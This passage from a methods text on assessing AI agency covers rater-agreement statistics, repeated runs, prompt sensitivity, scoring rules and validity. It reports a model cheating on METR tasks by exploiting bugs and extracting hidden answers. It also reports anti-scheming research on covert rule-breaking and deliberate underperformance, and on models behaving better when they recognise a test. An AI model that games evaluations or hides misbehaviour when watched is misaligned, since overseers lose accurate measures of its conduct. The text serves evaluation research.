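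Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both assessors answered yes for 80 of the 100 systems, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case. People judging whether a chatbot had referred explicitly to a relationship with its user agreed 95.57% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar chance-corrected measure, was only 0.101. With two possible answers, figures like these would arise if about 97% of all ratings were the same. An assessor should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa and include enough systems at each level.

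Plain kappa has a further weakness when the ratings are levels. It treats every disagreement as equally serious, whether the raters chose levels 3 and 4 or levels 0 and 4. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, usually by squaring the number of levels between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference observed}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

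Suppose two pairs of assessors each rate 40 systems from 0 to 4, and each pair agrees on 28. Every assessor uses each level eight times, so chance alone would produce 20% agreement and an average squared difference of 4.

| | Disagreements are one level apart | Disagreements are three levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Plain kappa | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.925 | 0.325 |

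Only weighted kappa distinguishes the pair that nearly agrees from the pair that doesn't. But squaring the differences assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which is the same assumption that makes averaging levels risky. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha avoids this assumption because it measures the distance between two levels by how many ratings fall between them, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) explains. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

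How much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale from behavioural science. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that this scale has no special authority for AI evaluation. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.67 in exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system can be released.

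Many researchers don't report agreement between raters. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure for it. He picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Caban and three language models each rated the papers, and they agreed closely on which papers lacked such a figure, with an alpha of 0.834. They agreed less about how many papers had used an unsuitable measure or none, which is harder to judge, and their estimates ranged from about 61% to 84%.

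### What raters have agreed on so far

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. Three language models sorted 1,535 responses from 448 developers by majority vote into five levels, from no AI involvement to full automation. Level 3, for example, was for developers who would let AI write code but wanted to approve it first. Two researchers then independently classified a random sample of 67 developers' sets of answers, with very high agreement (weighted kappa 0.94).

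The two researchers were classifying what people had written about the autonomy they would accept, so their agreement is not evidence that two assessors would agree when rating an AI system's own agency. Their task was also simpler because they followed a fixed series of questions, such as whether the developer required approval before the AI acted, and stopped at the first one that applied. About 8% of the responses were ambiguous and got a label between two levels. An assessor could use the same method in a rubric for AI systems, but would still have to test whether raters using it agreed.

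In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers rate the same ten applications made with AutoGen, open-source software for building agents. The researchers inspected each application's code and rated its autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for three or more raters, but agreement varied widely between attributes.

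| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa | Applications at lower / middle / higher autonomy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| How agents' interactions are organised | 0.67 | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Access to the environment | 0.60 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| How well people can monitor the system | 0.47 | 5 / 5 / 0 |
| Available actions | 0.30 | 0 / 2 / 8 |

The low kappa for actions may be partly due to the lack of variety, since eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level. If the individual ratings were spread like the final ones, the kappas for actions and organisation would correspond to similar raw agreement, about 78% and 80%. Cihon and colleagues also note that the raters couldn't always tell from the code what an application could do, because developers can add custom tools or use other software alongside AutoGen.

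Their results are encouraging for assessing autonomy and the reach of a system's tools, although ten applications are too few for precise estimates, and Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels. More importantly, people can't tell from such code whether a system revises its beliefs, keeps to a rule or starts its own projects. Agreement between raters on those components is largely untested, and only one rater used the Autonomous Agency Scale, which covers some of them.

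Reviewing someone else's rating is a weaker check than producing a separate one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. At least one other person reviewed every entry, and the researchers had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350. This rate is low, but a reviewer who can see an answer is more likely to agree with it than someone rating independently.

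Two assessors should score the same evidence before they discuss it. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents, a third person then reads both sets of scores and reasons, examines the work again and assigns the final grade. The original scores should stay in the record, because the final grade doesn't show how much the assessors disagreed. It also helps to record how often they were within one level of each other and whether one tended to give higher ratings.

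Averaging experts' ratings hides how much the experts disagree. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which concerns consciousness rather than agency, averaged ratings of language models from up to 16 experts for each question and left the differences between experts for later work.

A language model can act as a second rater, but running the same model twice tests only whether it gives consistent scores. Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, without strict criteria for each score. Anthropic treats the results as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. If Claude is the rater and the system being assessed also runs on Claude, a human rater or another company's model would be a more independent check.

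### Repeating the test

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so one run is weak evidence. The coding agent rewrote the logging code in 30 of 50 runs, or 60%. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate would be about 46% to 72%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many runs.

An interval can also show that a system's level is uncertain. An agent that adds unrequested work in 5 of 50 runs just meets the 10% cut-off for level 1 in the invented rubric for generative agency. But the interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the assessor should report "level 0 or 1".

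Fifty runs may also contain less information than they appear to. If the assessor uses ten bugs and runs each one five times, the agent may always rewrite code when fixing some bugs and never when fixing others. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs that would be equally informative as

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per bug, and *ρ* is how strongly results for the same bug are correlated. With *n* = 50, *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the test gives about as much information as 17 independent runs. Adding new bugs would usually help more than repeating the old ones.

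The assessor should also repeat the test on another day, because the developer may have updated the model or its scaffold. Raters can change how they apply the rubric over time, too. To check for this, the assessor can ask them to rescore some of the same transcripts a month later without seeing their earlier scores.

### Changing the prompt and the scaffold

Some changes to a test shouldn't affect the result. An agent's tendency to start unrequested work shouldn't depend on whether a bug report begins "Please fix" or "Fix", or on whether the scaffold passes files as plain text or in a structured format. Giving the agent a new tool is different because it changes the system being assessed.

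Suppose the assessor tries two wordings of the request in two scaffolds with the same tools, with 50 runs of each combination.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 30 rewrites | 28 rewrites |
| Wording 2 | 31 rewrites | 11 rewrites |

Changing only the wording or only the scaffold has little effect, but changing both cuts the rate of rewrites from 60% to 22%. An assessor who tested each change separately would have missed this. Assessors should report a range from 22% to 62% and note which combination produced the lowest rate. Averaging the four rates would give 50%, which doesn't describe the agent's behavior well under any of the four combinations.

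The simulated user can also affect an agent's score. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared language models playing customers with real people in four countries. An agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, the agent scored lower on difficult tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones than it did with real customers. The simulated customers were also unusually polite and asked more questions.

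These differences could matter even more for the companion chatbot, because its behaviour depends almost entirely on how one person responds. An assessor could test whether it keeps refusing to discuss a subject by using several simulated users, then comparing a sample of the results with conversations between the chatbot and volunteers.

### Changing the scoring rule

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR (2026) ran the model on its usual software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon. The model often tried to cheat by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

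| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95% of intervals calculated this way in repeated evaluations should contain the true value. The 95% is not the model's success rate, nor the share of its tasks that take between 5 and 40 hours. The interval is wide partly because few tasks provide information about such long horizons. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

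The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the scoring rule. The interval's upper end is eight times its lower end, but counting cheating as success makes the estimate about 24 times larger, raising it from 11.3 hours under the standard rule to 270. Readers who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% confidence interval 5 to 40" could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that 270 hours was ruled out.

Whether cheating counts as success also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranks below it under the standard rule, but may rank far above it if cheating counts as success.

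Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success can credit a model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

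METR also thinks the wording of tasks and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could change the estimate even under the same scoring rule.

An agency profile should record the cheating separately. If the model understood that a method was prohibited and used it anyway, that is evidence about normative agency, and treating the cheating only as a nuisance in a capability test would discard that evidence. The assessor should choose the main scoring rule before seeing any results, then publish the results under other reasonable rules too.

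### When a system recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

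Newer models raise the same concern. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model showed substantial awareness that it was being tested and reasoned about it, although METR didn't give a rate. METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming safer.

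A simple example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the coding agent rewrites code in 10% of runs when it recognises a test and in 60% when it doesn't. If it recognises half its tests, the assessor will observe

$$0.5\times10\%+0.5\times60\%=35\%$$

The rate on the company's live software could still be 60%. Running the same tests more often would make the 35% estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

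The distortion can also make a system appear to have more agency than it has. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems could imitate intentional behaviour during an evaluation but not show it in real use. A companion chatbot, for instance, might talk about its long-term plans whenever someone seems to be testing it for initiative.

An assessor can check for evaluation awareness by showing the model 50 transcripts from the sandbox and 50 from real work, and asking which are tests. If it labels 45 of the sandbox transcripts and 5 of the real ones as tests, it can tell them apart. If it labels 45 of each, it tends to suspect a test in either setting. The assessor can then remove cues such as invented company names or unusually tidy files, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

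Reading the agent's reasoning also helps, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing sandbox results with monitored work on live systems is a stronger check, as long as the tested behaviour is harmless enough to allow there. A test of whether an agent leaks customer data, for example, should not give it a real opportunity to do so.

### Whether the tests measure agency

Raters can agree perfectly on the scores even when the test is bad. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An assessor should therefore run the tests on systems whose results ought to be obvious. For example, a program that does nothing will never break a rule, so it would get a perfect score for normative competence on a test that counts only broken rules.

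Tests can also miss much of what they are supposed to cover. Caban describes an analysis that compared about 195,000 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in connection with the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none concerned evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A high average score on those benchmarks would give no information about some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

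The results should also predict how agents behave outside the test. If three agents rewrite code in 10%, 30% and 60% of sandbox runs, the company's records should show roughly the same order once the agents are at work. If they don't, the sandbox is probably a poor substitute for the job.

To find out whether the four components are separate, an assessor needs at least two ways to measure each one. For epistemic agency, for example, the assessor could test in a sandbox whether an agent seeks missing information, and review its work records for unprompted checks. Measures of the same component should agree with each other, and agree less with measures of the other components. Psychologists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity.

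Measuring each of four components in two ways gives eight sets of scores, or 28 pairs to compare. Correlation describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. The invented values below show three patterns the assessor might find.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Separate components | One underlying ability | Results depend on the method |
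|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same component, different methods | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Different components, same method | 12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different components, different methods | 12 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The first pattern would support reporting four results, and the second would support merging them, at least for the systems in the study. In the third, the sandbox scores are similar mainly because they come from the same sandbox. Levels are ordinal, so the assessor should use rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the systems.

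Low correlations alone don't prove that components are separate, because unreliable measurements also reduce them. If *r* is the true correlation between two components, and *R₁* and *R₂* are the reliabilities of their measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the assessor should expect to observe about

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, two measures of the same thing would correlate at only about 0.55 because of noise. An assessor who skipped the earlier checks could mistake that low correlation for evidence of distinct components.

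General capability can cause the opposite mistake, because a stronger model may score higher on several components at once. An assessor who also measures capability, for example with a time horizon, can compare systems of similar ability.

The sample of systems also matters. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Such a sample is much less varied than 30 unrelated systems would be, and a correlation within it might reflect how three companies train their models. The four-part division has not yet passed a test of this kind, so assessors should be willing to merge or divide components if the results support doing so.

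### Rules for reporting

An assessor should report a range wherever the evidence supports more than one value. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for the 50% time horizon before giving its best estimate of 162 minutes. Staufer and colleagues place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 for autonomy because its independence depends on how people use it. The assessor should also explain whether a range reflects uncertainty from a small number of runs or real variation between situations.

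Each result also needs a label for its type of evidence. Presgraves uses "longitudinal" for long periods of direct interaction and "documentation-based" for provisional ratings from sources such as public documents. A third label, "controlled test", would suit sandbox experiments. The label describes how the assessor obtained the evidence and doesn't guarantee its quality.

The report should state how many raters there were, whether they worked independently, whether they have any connection with the developer, and how closely they agreed. If there was only one rater, it should list agreement as "not tested".

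Assessors must be able to answer "not measurable". Forcing them to choose a number encourages them to guess, and readers can't distinguish a guess from a finding. Anthropic allowed Claude to answer "not inferable" when a record contained too little information. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they found no public information, "none" when they confirmed that something was absent, and "not applicable" when the question didn't fit the agent. Assessors should give a score of zero only when they have confirmed absence.

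An invented report for the coding agent might look like this.

| Component | Result | Type of evidence | Raters and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Level 4. Can take the website offline without approval | Controlled test and documentation | Two, same level |
| Epistemic | Level 2. Updating about outages not measurable, because stated probabilities changed with the wording | Controlled test | Two, same level |
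| Normative | Level 1 or 2, depending on whether retrying after a refusal counts as resistance | Controlled test | Two, one level apart |
| Generative | Level 1. Unrequested rewrites in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on prompt and scaffold | Controlled test | One, agreement not tested |

A rating of Level 2 for normative agency would put the agent over the hypothetical regulator's threshold for loss of control, so the regulator should ask for more tests of how the agent responds to refusals.
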